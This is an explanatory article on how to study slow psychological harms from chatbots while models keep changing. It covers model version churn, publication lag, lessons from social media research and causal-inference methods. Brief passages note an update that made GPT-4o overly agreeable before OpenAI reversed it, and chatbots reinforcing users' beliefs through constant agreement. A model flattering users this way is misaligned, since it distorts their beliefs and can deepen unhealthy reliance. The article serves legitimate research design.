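# Studying slow-acting psychological harms from AI when models change every few months

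## Slow harms and fast-changing AI systems

Slow-acting psychological harms from AI are changes for the worse in a person's mood, relationships, abilities or beliefs that build up over months or years of using an AI system. Most of the concern is about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These hold written or spoken conversations using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce the next words of a reply. People use chatbots for work, homework, advice and companionship, and a few products, such as Replika, are marketed mainly for companionship. It is hard for researchers to find out whether such use harms anyone, because any harm may take a year or more to appear and companies replace the systems every few months.

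ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Therapy and companionship are among the prominent uses of generative AI in an analysis cited by *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), although emotional conversations seem to be concentrated among the more engaged users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the people active in a given week and in 0.03% of messages. With 700 million users, 0.15% is about a million people. Attachment is not harmful in itself, though, and a weekly count cannot show whether the same people were more or less attached a year earlier.

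### What might build up, and what might help

Researchers discuss loneliness more than any other harm. People often turn to an AI companion because they are lonely, but time spent with it may replace time with other people and leave them lonelier. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes this loop, drawing on earlier work on longer-term companion use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction.

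Dependence could grow as a person gets used to settling every worry with the chatbot and finds it harder each time to manage without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "emotional dependence" to mean something fairly severe: intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. People who hand over their writing or reasoning may lose skill and confidence because they stop practising. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, cites research linking chatbot use to poorer understanding and learning and less critical thinking. Beliefs may drift when a chatbot agrees with a person day after day, because each reply adds a little confidence to an idea that a friend would have questioned.

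The same uses have benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* notes that chatbots designed for clinical purposes have reduced depression and distress, though their long-term effects are still uncertain, and that users of ordinary chatbots report short-term relief. The same person can also experience both benefit and harm. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that sorted AI companion users into types. One type, "satisfied dependents", reported less loneliness but also scored higher on problematic use. A study that measured only loneliness would count these users as successes because it would miss their problematic use.

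An acute harm closely follows its cause. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user dangerous advice and the user is injured hours later, an investigator can read the log. Companies can also build alarms for such cases. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that may alert a person chosen by the user when automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious suicide risk. Slow harms are much harder to detect this way. Each of three hundred conversations may be friendly and sensible, while the harm comes from their cumulative effect or from what the person did not do during the time spent on them. Some cases fall in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to emerging research on chatbots that encourage delusional thinking, which may develop gradually and end in a crisis.

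### The basic terms

A man might talk with a chatbot for an hour every evening and, eighteen months later, see his friends half as often as before. His exposure is how much he has used the chatbot, for what purpose and in which versions. The outcome is what researchers measure to see whether he has been harmed, in this case his contact with friends. Latency is the time between the exposure and when the harm becomes detectable. If the latency were a year, a three-month study would miss a real harm.

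Confounding occurs when users and non-users differ in something besides the use itself that also affects the outcome. Perhaps the man had just divorced, and the divorce left him with free evenings and half as many friends. His chatbot use would then appear to have caused the loss of friends, when the divorce was the cause. This is a serious possibility with companion use, because lonely and anxious people may be the most likely to start. One study cited in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that loneliness and social anxiety may be the key predictors of problematic use.

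A cohort study follows the same people and records exposure before outcome. It can show that heavy use came before the loss of friends, but confounding may still explain the link. In a randomised trial, researchers assign chatbot use by chance, so the groups differ only by luck at the start. This deals with confounding far better, but participants must stick to an assigned habit, which is hard to keep up for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the present evidence on mental health limited because the research is at an early stage, samples are small and long-term studies are lacking.

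### What changes when "the model" changes

Both designs are easiest to interpret when the exposure stays the same throughout. Exposure to a chatbot rarely does, and the name shown on screen is a poor guide to whether it has changed. A version is one identifiable state of an AI product, made up of the model, system prompt, memory, tools and safety settings. Each part can change independently.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, largely determine how it responds. A company can change them by retraining the model and still keep the model's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT, in January, March and April 2025. The company reversed the April update within days because the replies had become overly agreeable. After an update in August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed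 but did not yet have a good way to measure this.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that most providers keep it hidden and that language models are extremely sensitive to small differences in such text. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt.

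A chatbot's memory carries details from one conversation into later ones, so two people using the same model get different replies. In June 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's memory update automatically and doubled its capacity for paying users. Someone who had confided in ChatGPT for a year may have noticed these changes more than any new model.

Routing decides which model answers. A user who reaches a usage limit drops to a smaller one. By October 2025, OpenAI was also sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to a model it chose. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed these switches could happen mid-chat, whatever model the user had picked. This complicates mental health research because the users of most interest were the least likely to be talking to the model they had selected.

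Safety settings can directly affect the suspected harm. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance. In January 2026 the company began estimating from account behaviour which users were under 18, to give them a more protected version. Users have also been able to turn ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm up or down since December 2025.

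Some of these changes reach users without notice. Michaelov and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's updates do not always reach everyone at once and that, at least in the past, OpenAI did not always announce them. On a test of whether a number is prime, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has also changed GPT-5.2 without renaming it. In January 2026 it shortened the time the model spent reasoning in two settings and, by accident, in a third. It corrected the mistake on 4 February and explained the changes that day.

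### Releases and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the main changes to ChatGPT's consumer models, with some releases by other companies for comparison. The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's notes and from Wu, except those in the last two rows, which come from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that collects company announcements. Dates for the other companies come from Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026).

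| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers |
| 25–29 April 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o, then reverses the update |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default in ChatGPT; OpenAI removes GPT-4o and later restores it after users object |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 from ChatGPT |
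| 3–5 March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 11 March 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-5.1 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 Preview |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default in ChatGPT |
| 19 May 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5; after an interruption, access returns on 1 July |
| 12 June 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-5.2 |
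| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 8–9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-Live-1 for voice and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users |
| 16 July 2026 | xAI announces Grok 4.5 |
| Early August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default for free users of ChatGPT |
| 7–8 October 2026 | GPT-6 reaches paying users of ChatGPT, then free users |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-5.5 |
| 23 December 2026 (planned) | OpenAI retires GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat |

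A person who opened a free ChatGPT account in August 2025 and never changed the settings would have had seven default models by October 2026: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.5, 5.6 and 6. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for 119 days and GPT-5.2 for 183. In June 2026 OpenAI said that, as a general rule, a model stays in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor is released. A researcher who enrolled people on the first day of GPT-5.1 and planned to study their use of it for a year would have lost access to the model after four months.

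GPT-4o is the exception, because it spent 641 days in ChatGPT by Wu's count, 451 of them as the default, which is long enough for a one-year follow-up. But several versions ran under that name, and people outside OpenAI can no longer test the later ones, because the last fixed, dated copy released through OpenAI's API (the interface that programmers and researchers use) is from November 2024. The psychologist Amy Orben and the computational social scientist J. Nathan Matias argue that science as now organised is too slow for products that change daily or weekly, according to a University of Cambridge summary.

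### How old the evidence is when it appears

Writing up and publishing a study adds to the delay. Iacono audited 40 empirical studies of generative AI that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. For each one, he counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, and the middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478 days.

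| What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Median age of newest model, all 40 studies | 281 days |
| Median age, 25 journal articles | 395 days |
| Median age, 14 preprints | 56 days |
| Studies that included a model family with a newer public successor | 35 of 40 |
| Studies that gave a precise model identifier | 7 of 40 |
| Studies that clearly reran tests on a successor | 3 of 40 |

Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, generally tested much newer models. In three preprints from a single day in July 2026, however, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. The method also makes studies look somewhat more current than they are, since a paper that ran its main experiment on an old model counts as new if it added a new model late.

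The audit is small, and its figures describe only the 40 studies that Iacono chose by hand for variety, without a fixed search. No second person checked the coding. He produced the paper in two days with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which found candidate studies, ran calculations and drafted text, while he checked the sources and made the decisions. All 40 studies happened to include an OpenAI model. A much larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which Iacono cites, covered more than 18,000 records and found that the models tested were substantially less capable than the best available. So the lag is probably real, even if 281 days is not the right figure for the whole field. It is likely to be longer for slow harms, because a cohort study that waits a year for its outcome adds that year to the time needed for analysis and publication.

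The missing identifiers may do more lasting damage than the lag. An old result about a known version still describes that version, and later researchers can compare it with results for other versions. If a paper reports only that its participants used "ChatGPT", nobody can later work out which system prompt, memory or routing they had.

Iacono expects claims about what current models can do to go out of date quickly, and claims about people and institutions, such as those about trust, learning or work habits, to last longer. Nobody has yet validated this proposal, and he adds that the model remains part of what the study tested. How long a finding about a slow harm lasts depends largely on what causes the harm. If chatbots make people lonelier simply by taking up their evenings, a finding from 2025 may still hold in 2027, because newer models can take up the same time. If the cause is the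 way a model behaves, such as constant agreement or shows of affection, the next update could remove it or make it stronger. Wu notes that OpenAI has said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If so, a study of reliance among GPT-4o users may overstate the risk to people who started later. People who used chatbots before and after the change are a separate group.

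## What the dispute over social media and mental health teaches

For most of a decade, researchers have disputed whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Social media posed much the same problem for them as chatbots do for researchers now. It spread within a few years, companies kept changing it, and its suspected harms would build up slowly. Each side found real mistakes in the other's work, and researchers studying AI can adopt fixes for most of them before starting a study.

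### From trend lines to correlations

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, drew attention to the timing. She told NPR that American teenagers went out with their friends about equally often for nearly thirty years from 1976, but that their outings slipped in 2004 and fell steeply from 2010 (Michigan Public, 2023). The share of teenagers using social media every day rose from about half in 2009 to 85% in 2017. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt took up the argument in his After Babel newsletter post *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023), pointing out that 57% of teenage girls reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in the latest national survey, up from 36% in 2011.

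Two trends that move together are weak evidence that one caused the other, because many other things changed in the same years. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, call blaming such a trend on one invention "mono-causal technological determinism". The temptation to do this will be at least as strong with AI. ChatGPT became available in many countries at once in late 2022, soon after the pandemic disrupted teenagers' schooling and friendships, so a rise in loneliness since then could have several explanations. A study of AI should compare people whose exposure differed during the same months, and treat a national trend only as a reason to investigate.

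Twenge and her colleagues also compared individuals, using large surveys in which teenagers reported both their screen use and their mood. They found that heavier users reported worse moods. The dispute over this finding was about how researchers choose among the many ways of analysing one survey.

### Running every defensible analysis

Such surveys contain dozens of questions about well-being and several about technology. A researcher must decide which to combine and what else to adjust for, usually after the data are public. In 2019, Amy Orben and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski addressed this problem with a specification curve, a method that runs all the reasonable analyses instead of just one. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's thesis, sets out the steps.

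She first listed the choices: which well-being questions to average, how to measure technology use, and whether to adjust for background factors such as family income. Each combination of choices is a specification. For each one, she ran a regression to estimate how much well-being differs between teenagers who use technology more and those who use it less. She then plotted the results as a curve, from most negative to most positive. A panel under the curve marks the choices behind each point, so a reader can see which ones change the result.

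The British survey allowed 603,979,752 specifications. Teenagers answered 24 well-being questions and their caregivers answered 25. Any set of questions from one informant could form the outcome, which gives 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2 possible measures. Each could be combined with six ways to measure technology use, with or without adjustment. Orben ran 20,004 of these specifications, along with 372 for one American survey and 40,966 for another.

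The three surveys covered 355,358 teenagers between 2007 and 2016. The median coefficients were −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. A coefficient of −0.035 means that a teenager whose technology use was one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between people) above average scored 0.035 standard deviations lower on well-being. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. To test whether the link could be due to chance, Orben subtracted the estimated link from the data, drew 500 random samples from what remained, and repeated the analysis on each. None gave a median as large as the original.

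The link was real but tiny. The association between eating potatoes and well-being was 0.86 times as strong, and the one for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as strong. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a policy change.

The choices still mattered, as the British results show.

| Analyses of the British survey | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
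| Without adjustment for background factors | −0.068 |
| With adjustment | −0.005 |
| Well-being as teenagers reported it | −0.046 |
| Well-being as caregivers reported it | About 0 |
| Hours of social media only | −0.056 |

Adjusting for background factors removed most of the link, which suggests confounding. But those factors included closeness to parents and attitudes to school, and heavy use might change both. If it does, adjusting for them removes part of the harm from the estimate too. The gap between teenagers' and caregivers' reports is also ambiguous. A gloomy teenager may report both more screen time and a worse mood, or a parent may miss a child's distress.

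A specification curve shows the results of all the defensible analyses, which stops researchers from picking only the most striking or most reassuring result. The analysis of social media that Twenge and her colleagues published stood at the 12th percentile of the possible results, towards the negative end. The curve cannot show which analysis is right, or repair a fault that they all share, such as people's poor recall of their own use. An AI study can use this method by listing its defensible analyses in advance and reporting all of them. The team should also draw a diagram of what it thinks causes what, to avoid adjusting for a consequence of chatbot use.

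### Why one small number divided the two sides

Haidt and Twenge replied that six choices in the analysis, each defensible, had together hidden a larger association. The comparison with potatoes covered all digital technology, including television. They and their colleagues reran the analysis on the same surveys and reproduced Orben and Przybylski's results exactly. When they limited it to girls and social media, the correlation rose to about 0.20, according to Haidt's After Babel post. Orben's 2020 literature review put the correlation for both sexes between 0.10 and 0.15. By 2023, the two sides' estimates were fairly close.

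They still disagreed about what it meant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.20 explains 4%. If a fifth of girls are heavy users, and depression affects 20% of them and 10% of the other girls, the correlation is only 0.12 and use explains 1.5% of the variation, even though heavy users have twice the risk. The same result can therefore seem trivial to someone who reads the percentage but serious to a doctor who compares the risks. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that, in the British survey, depression was roughly twice as common among 14-year-olds who spent at least five hours a day on social media as among those who spent under an hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65.

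The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, observes that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people, though many scholars would think it trivial (cited in WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, 2026).

None of this shows that the association is causal, and the larger figures can also mislead. Haidt and Rausch take an estimate that the odds of depression rise by 13% with each daily hour of social media use, apply it to the average American teenager's five hours, and conclude that the risk rises by more than half. This assumes that each hour raises the risk equally, but Haidt's earlier post described a curve on which moderate users were often no worse off than non-users.

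Researchers who study chatbots should therefore report how many people had the outcome at each level of use, along with the correlation. Before they see the results, they should also decide how large a difference would matter.

### Which came first, and in whom

A survey taken on one day cannot show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. Both may happen, each reinforcing the other. Surveys that follow the same people over time help, but the two camps disagree about these too. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued that where researchers find links over time, young people who already have mental health problems are using the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support her claim. They point to a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, though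 they accept that the reverse also occurs. Mansfield and colleagues found that associations shrink once researchers account for how people felt at the start.

Studies of social media seem more likely to find harm when they leave more time between measurements. Of 40 longitudinal studies that Haidt had collected by 2023, only one of the seven that measured people at intervals of a week or less found evidence of harm, compared with 24 of the 33 that used intervals of a month or more. Haidt takes this as a sign of withdrawal, in which people who stop using social media feel worse before they feel better. The count includes studies of unequal quality, and journals may be slower to publish null results, but it is a good reason not to test for a slow harm with a daily diary alone.

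Even in a long study, researchers can mistake differences between people for changes within them. If shy teenagers always use social media more than others and always feel lonelier, use and loneliness will go together across the group, even if no teenager gets lonelier in the months when they use it more. Advising them to cut down would then do nothing. Researchers can remove such stable differences by estimating the within-person effect, which is the link between changes in one person's use and changes in that person's outcome. But an event can still change both. Haidt's post infers causation when a teenager's mood shifts in the week after a change in use, but bullying at school could drive a girl off Instagram and lower her mood in the same week.

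The problem could be worse for companion chatbots, since loneliness may lead people to use them. Researchers need to measure loneliness before use becomes heavy, then measure both loneliness and use at every round, with rounds spaced to suit the suspected delay before an effect appears.

### Averages that hide groups and ages

Averages can also hide harm by combining different outcomes. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and reported a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this average combined mood with outcomes such as social well-being. Hancock's team had found correlations of 0.18 for anxiety alone and 0.13 for depression. If a product gave people company but also made them anxious, its average effect on well-being could be zero.

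Combining data from different groups of people can also hide effects. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which the link between hours of use and poor mental health was strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Benefits may also differ between groups. Mansfield and colleagues cite smaller studies in which social media supported the well-being of LGBTQIA+ young people and helped Black teenagers develop a positive identity. They say surveys often lack the detail to examine such groups and rarely include teenagers in poorer countries.

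A researcher who splits the data into twenty subgroups will probably find an alarming result in one of them by luck. The specification curve for girls is persuasive partly because many earlier studies had already found stronger links for girls. Researchers studying chatbots might name lonely adults, young teenagers and people with a history of delusions as groups of concern before the study begins, and recruit enough of each to get a usable answer.

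### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before the general public could join in 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment, matching the date Facebook arrived at each college with more than 350,000 responses to a long-running survey of students' health. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This removes the effects of fixed differences between colleges and of anything that affected all of them equally. The comparison is valid only if mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Facebook.

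After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by about 0.085 standard deviations. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports that depression rose by 9% and generalised anxiety disorder by 12%. These increases are relative, so if 100 students in 1,000 had been depressed, a 9% rise would make it 109. Students also reported more often that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

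This is some of the best causal evidence in the dispute, but it concerns a version of Facebook that no longer exists. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook in those years was a service for students, without a content feed or general photo sharing. The estimate covers only college students using that version. Whether it applies to a 13-year-old on TikTok depends on the mechanism. Social comparison may have survived the redesigns or grown stronger, but the college data cannot show whether it did.

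The models that AI researchers study will change within months rather than years. Researchers should record who gained access to which version and when, because a staggered release is hard to reconstruct afterwards. They should also measure the suspected mechanism as well as the harm, so that others can judge whether the finding applies to later versions.

### Experiments in giving it up

In a deactivation experiment, researchers choose at random which users stop using a product for a set time. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, working with Meta, ran two before the 2020 US election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. In each, some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the control group did so for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, those who stayed off for the full period ended 0.060 standard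 deviations better than the control group for Facebook and 0.041 better for Instagram. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, though these patterns came from exploratory analysis.

Smaller trials have found larger benefits. Haidt and Rausch cite a pooled analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson analyzed 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. When other researchers split Ferguson's studies by length, breaks of under a week made people feel worse by 0.175 and longer ones made them feel better by 0.156, which fits the idea of withdrawal. But participants in all these trials know whether they have stopped, and many have heard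 that stopping is good for them, so some of the benefit may come from expectation.

Haidt and Rausch use the pooled results to show how much a small shift could matter. In their example, a well-being scale has a mean of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 7, and roughly 7.7% of people score under 41, which suggests depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would drop by a third, to about 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone gains equally and that a result from volunteers over a few weeks holds for the population. With the 0.06 from the Facebook experiment, the share would drop by about a tenth.

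Other critics think these trials understate the harm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares them to testing a language-learning app by taking it away from long-time users for a week. The users would still speak the language, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Harm from years of social media use may likewise outlast a break. An experiment on X gives some evidence that stopping does not simply reverse the effects of starting. Switching on the platform's algorithmic feed affected the political opinions of people who had not been using it, but switching it off had no detectable effect on people who had.

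A deactivation experiment with a chatbot can show how a few weeks' break affects current users. Finding little change would not show that years of use are harmless. Researchers need a break long enough to outlast withdrawal. They can also study what happens when people start using companion chatbots, while they can still find people who have hardly used them. That opportunity has largely passed for social media.

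### When one person cannot leave alone

Haidt raises a deeper objection to all research on individuals. He imagines a 12-year-old girl who spends five hours a day on Instagram in 2011, when none of her friends has an account. If Instagram makes her anxious, quitting will help. By 2015, all her friends have joined. If she quits, she loses touch with them, and the loneliness may outweigh the relief. In that case, a trial that took only her off Instagram would find no benefit, even if every girl in her class would be happier if nobody had joined. A study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn gives this some support. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked to imagine that most others on campus would quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have paid for it to happen.

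A trial usually assumes that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Bak-Coleman and colleagues show how badly this assumption can fail. In an experiment on Facebook, messages about voting brought out some 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 indirectly, through friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. The usual solution is to randomise whole groups of connected people, such as schools, as a Cambridge trial of teenagers' social media use is doing. The college study also partly avoids this problem, because Facebook came to an entire campus and the survey included students who never joined.

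The objection applies less directly to chatbots, because each person talks to the program alone, and someone who stops using ChatGPT does not lose touch with friends who still use it. Individual trials may be adequate for studying loss of skill, since one student's use of AI to write essays has little effect on another's writing. But if half of a teenager's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, they have less time for the friend who does not, and that friend may become lonelier without ever using one. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the harm, because both groups would have suffered it. A student who gives up chatbots while classmates keep using them may also get lower marks and feel worse as a result. Where an outcome depends on other people's use of AI, researchers should randomise whole classes or friendship groups, or at least ask participants how much those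 around them use it.

### Faults that AI research may repeat

Mansfield and colleagues expect many of these faults to return. They examined 25 prominent reviews of research on young people's technology use and mental health. Of the 12 systematic reviews, 11 assessed the quality of the studies they included, but only four considered those assessments in their main findings. Weak studies could therefore count as much as strong ones. Mansfield and colleagues chose the reviews by how much attention they attracted online, so the sample represents the research that reached the public better than the field as a whole.

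The research team quoted by the University of Oxford (2025) is especially worried that studies will ask teenagers how many hours a day they use AI. "Screen time" already lumped together schoolwork, gossip and bullying. Hours of AI use would be even vaguer, since AI is inside search engines, homework tools and social media. The team recommends first talking with young users to learn what they do, then collecting records of their behaviour, and only then designing large trials. It warns that without lessons from the past, the field could be "back to square one" in ten years.

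The order is sensible, but it is slow for a product whose versions last a few months. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest saving time by asking smaller questions. Learning whether ranking posts by engagement leads teenagers to unhealthy overuse would tell a government or a company what to change, whereas learning that social media lowers well-being on average would not. A trial of one feature is also easier to run for a long time than a trial of giving up social media entirely, and it compares two situations that could really exist. With chatbots, researchers could vary memory or emotional warmth and leave the rest alone. Such features recur from one version to the next, so the answer is more likely to stay useful.

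### Who holds the data

Social media companies know what their users see and do, and outside researchers mostly do not. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this imbalance can distort the research record without any fraud. A company can keep unwelcome results private, publish favourable ones, and fund academics whose sincere research interests happen to suit the company. Its own scientists work under non-disclosure agreements.

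In November 2025, a lawsuit by American school districts revealed that Meta had run a deactivation experiment in 2020 called Project Mercury. According to Haidt and Rausch, Meta's own summary was that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Participants' expectations are a weakness of such trials, but publishing the study would have let others judge how serious the problem was here.

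Uneven standards of proof can also bias the record. In a paper on benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no effect. The studies of possible harm around the 2020 election used a stricter standard that corrects for the number of outcomes tested. One result, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, had a probability of 1.5% before correction and 7.6% after it, so it did not count as significant. Correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, but researchers should apply it to benefits as well as harms.

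A researcher's ties to a company do not determine what the researcher will find. Levy, who helped find harm in the college study, was an unpaid member of Facebook's election research project. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre, two of Mansfield's co-authors, declare that they contribute to a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, which solicited their contributions without Meta's approval. Readers still need to know about such ties. AI companies hold even more revealing records, since their logs contain what users confide. Before accepting access to these records, outside researchers should secure the right to publish whatever they find and register the same standard of evidence for benefits and harms.

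### The dispute in 2026

The leading disputants still disagree, though now about somewhat different things. Haidt and Rausch are confident that social media is not safe for adolescents today. They treat whether it caused the decline in mental health during the 2010s as a separate question, and think it highly plausible that it did. They ask readers to apply the civil court standard, that a claim is more likely true than not, because they think wrongly clearing social media would harm children far more than wrongly blaming it. Then, in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young user, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta, as After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026) reports. Those verdicts also rested on internal documents and the companies' conduct, so they do not settle the scientific question.

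Przybylski remains doubtful about how others summarise the evidence. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three high-profile reports on social media and adolescents. The reports reached different conclusions and shared less than 1% of their sources. One of the best-known reviews, published by the American National Academies in 2024, concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

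Orben is harder to place in either camp. She co-wrote the 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, which argues that small or null results from trials of individuals should not reassure anyone about effects on society. This argument does not contradict her 2019 result, which concerned correlations across individuals, but it limits what anyone can conclude from such a result.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Welsey‐Smith and Fleming (2025), in *Social media in children and young people*, accept that the harms look small and the causes complex, but still favour precautions because nearly every teenager is exposed. Mansfield and colleagues fear that bans based on weak evidence will themselves do harm, and that age limits shift the burden from companies to parents. Better data would not fully reconcile them, because they weigh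 a missed harm and a needless restriction differently. Researchers who begin a long study of chatbots can at least write down, before they see the results, which findings would lead them to recommend action and which would change their minds.

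## Stating the question when "the AI" is many versions

The question "Does AI use cause loneliness?" could have different answers depending on the kind of use and what it is compared with. One person might confide in a companion app every night, while another asks ChatGPT for a recipe twice a month. Without AI, they might have spent the time with friends or watching television. A study that does not specify which comparison it is making will mix several effects into one result that is hard to interpret.

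In *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to specify, before analysing any data, the treatment and its possible levels, the outcome, the population, and the outcomes each person could have had. Researchers need these to state the estimand, the exact quantity the study aims to estimate. For chatbots, the treatment is the hardest of these to define, because companies keep changing it.

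### Potential outcomes and consistency

Suppose a woman would score 46 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100 after a year with a chatbot, and 42 after the same year without one. These are her potential outcomes, written Y(1) and Y(0). The effect of the chatbot on her is Y(1) − Y(0), or 4 points. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because she lives through the year only once. Researchers instead estimate the average effect in a group, using non-users' scores in place of the scores users would have had without the chatbot, but confounding can bias this comparison.

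A second problem is the notation. Y(1) implies that the woman would have the same outcome after "a year with a chatbot" whichever chatbot she used. The consistency assumption is that the exposure is defined well enough for this to be true. If it holds, the loneliness researchers observe in a user is what that person would have felt if someone had assigned them the same exposure.

*Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) uses an imaginary trial of cycling to show how the assumption can fail. Researchers tell half the participants, chosen at random, to ride 30 miles a week, and count how many lose five pounds. Unknown to the researchers, some ride on a flat stretch of the path and others over hills. Some people would lose the weight only on the hills, where they have to work hard, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. Whether cycling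 works for these people depends on the terrain, which nobody recorded. Although randomisation makes the riders and non-riders comparable, it doesn't specify which kind of cycling is being tested.

Having many versions is a problem only if they lead to different outcomes. If people lost the same amount of weight exercising on hills as on flat ground, researchers studying weight loss could ignore the terrain. Epidemiologists call this lack of difference between versions treatment-variation irrelevance, and it can hold for one outcome but not another. For example, changing how long a model reasons before it answers may not affect a student's loneliness, but it could affect how often the student works through a problem alone.

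### The average over versions

In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (2011), the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán worked out what an ordinary study estimates when versions do matter. In one of their examples, surgery, the surgeon is part of the version. Patients often cannot choose their surgeon, and a health service cannot give every operation to its best one. VanderWeele and Hernán argue that the average result across the surgeons patients actually get may therefore be the most useful figure.

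VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, gives a simple form of the result. Applied to chatbots, it is:

Average outcome with use = Σ E[Y(k) | c] × P(k | use, c) × P(c)

The sum runs over every version k and every type of person c, such as "women over 60 who live alone". E[Y(k) | c] is the average loneliness that people of type c would have if they all used version k. P(k | use, c) is the share of type-c users who had version k, and P(c) is the share of the population that is type c. The effect of use is this sum minus the corresponding average for non-use.

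The formula describes a trial that nobody has run. In one group, each person would receive a version of the AI drawn at random from those that similar users actually had. The other group would go without the AI in the various ways that similar non-users did.

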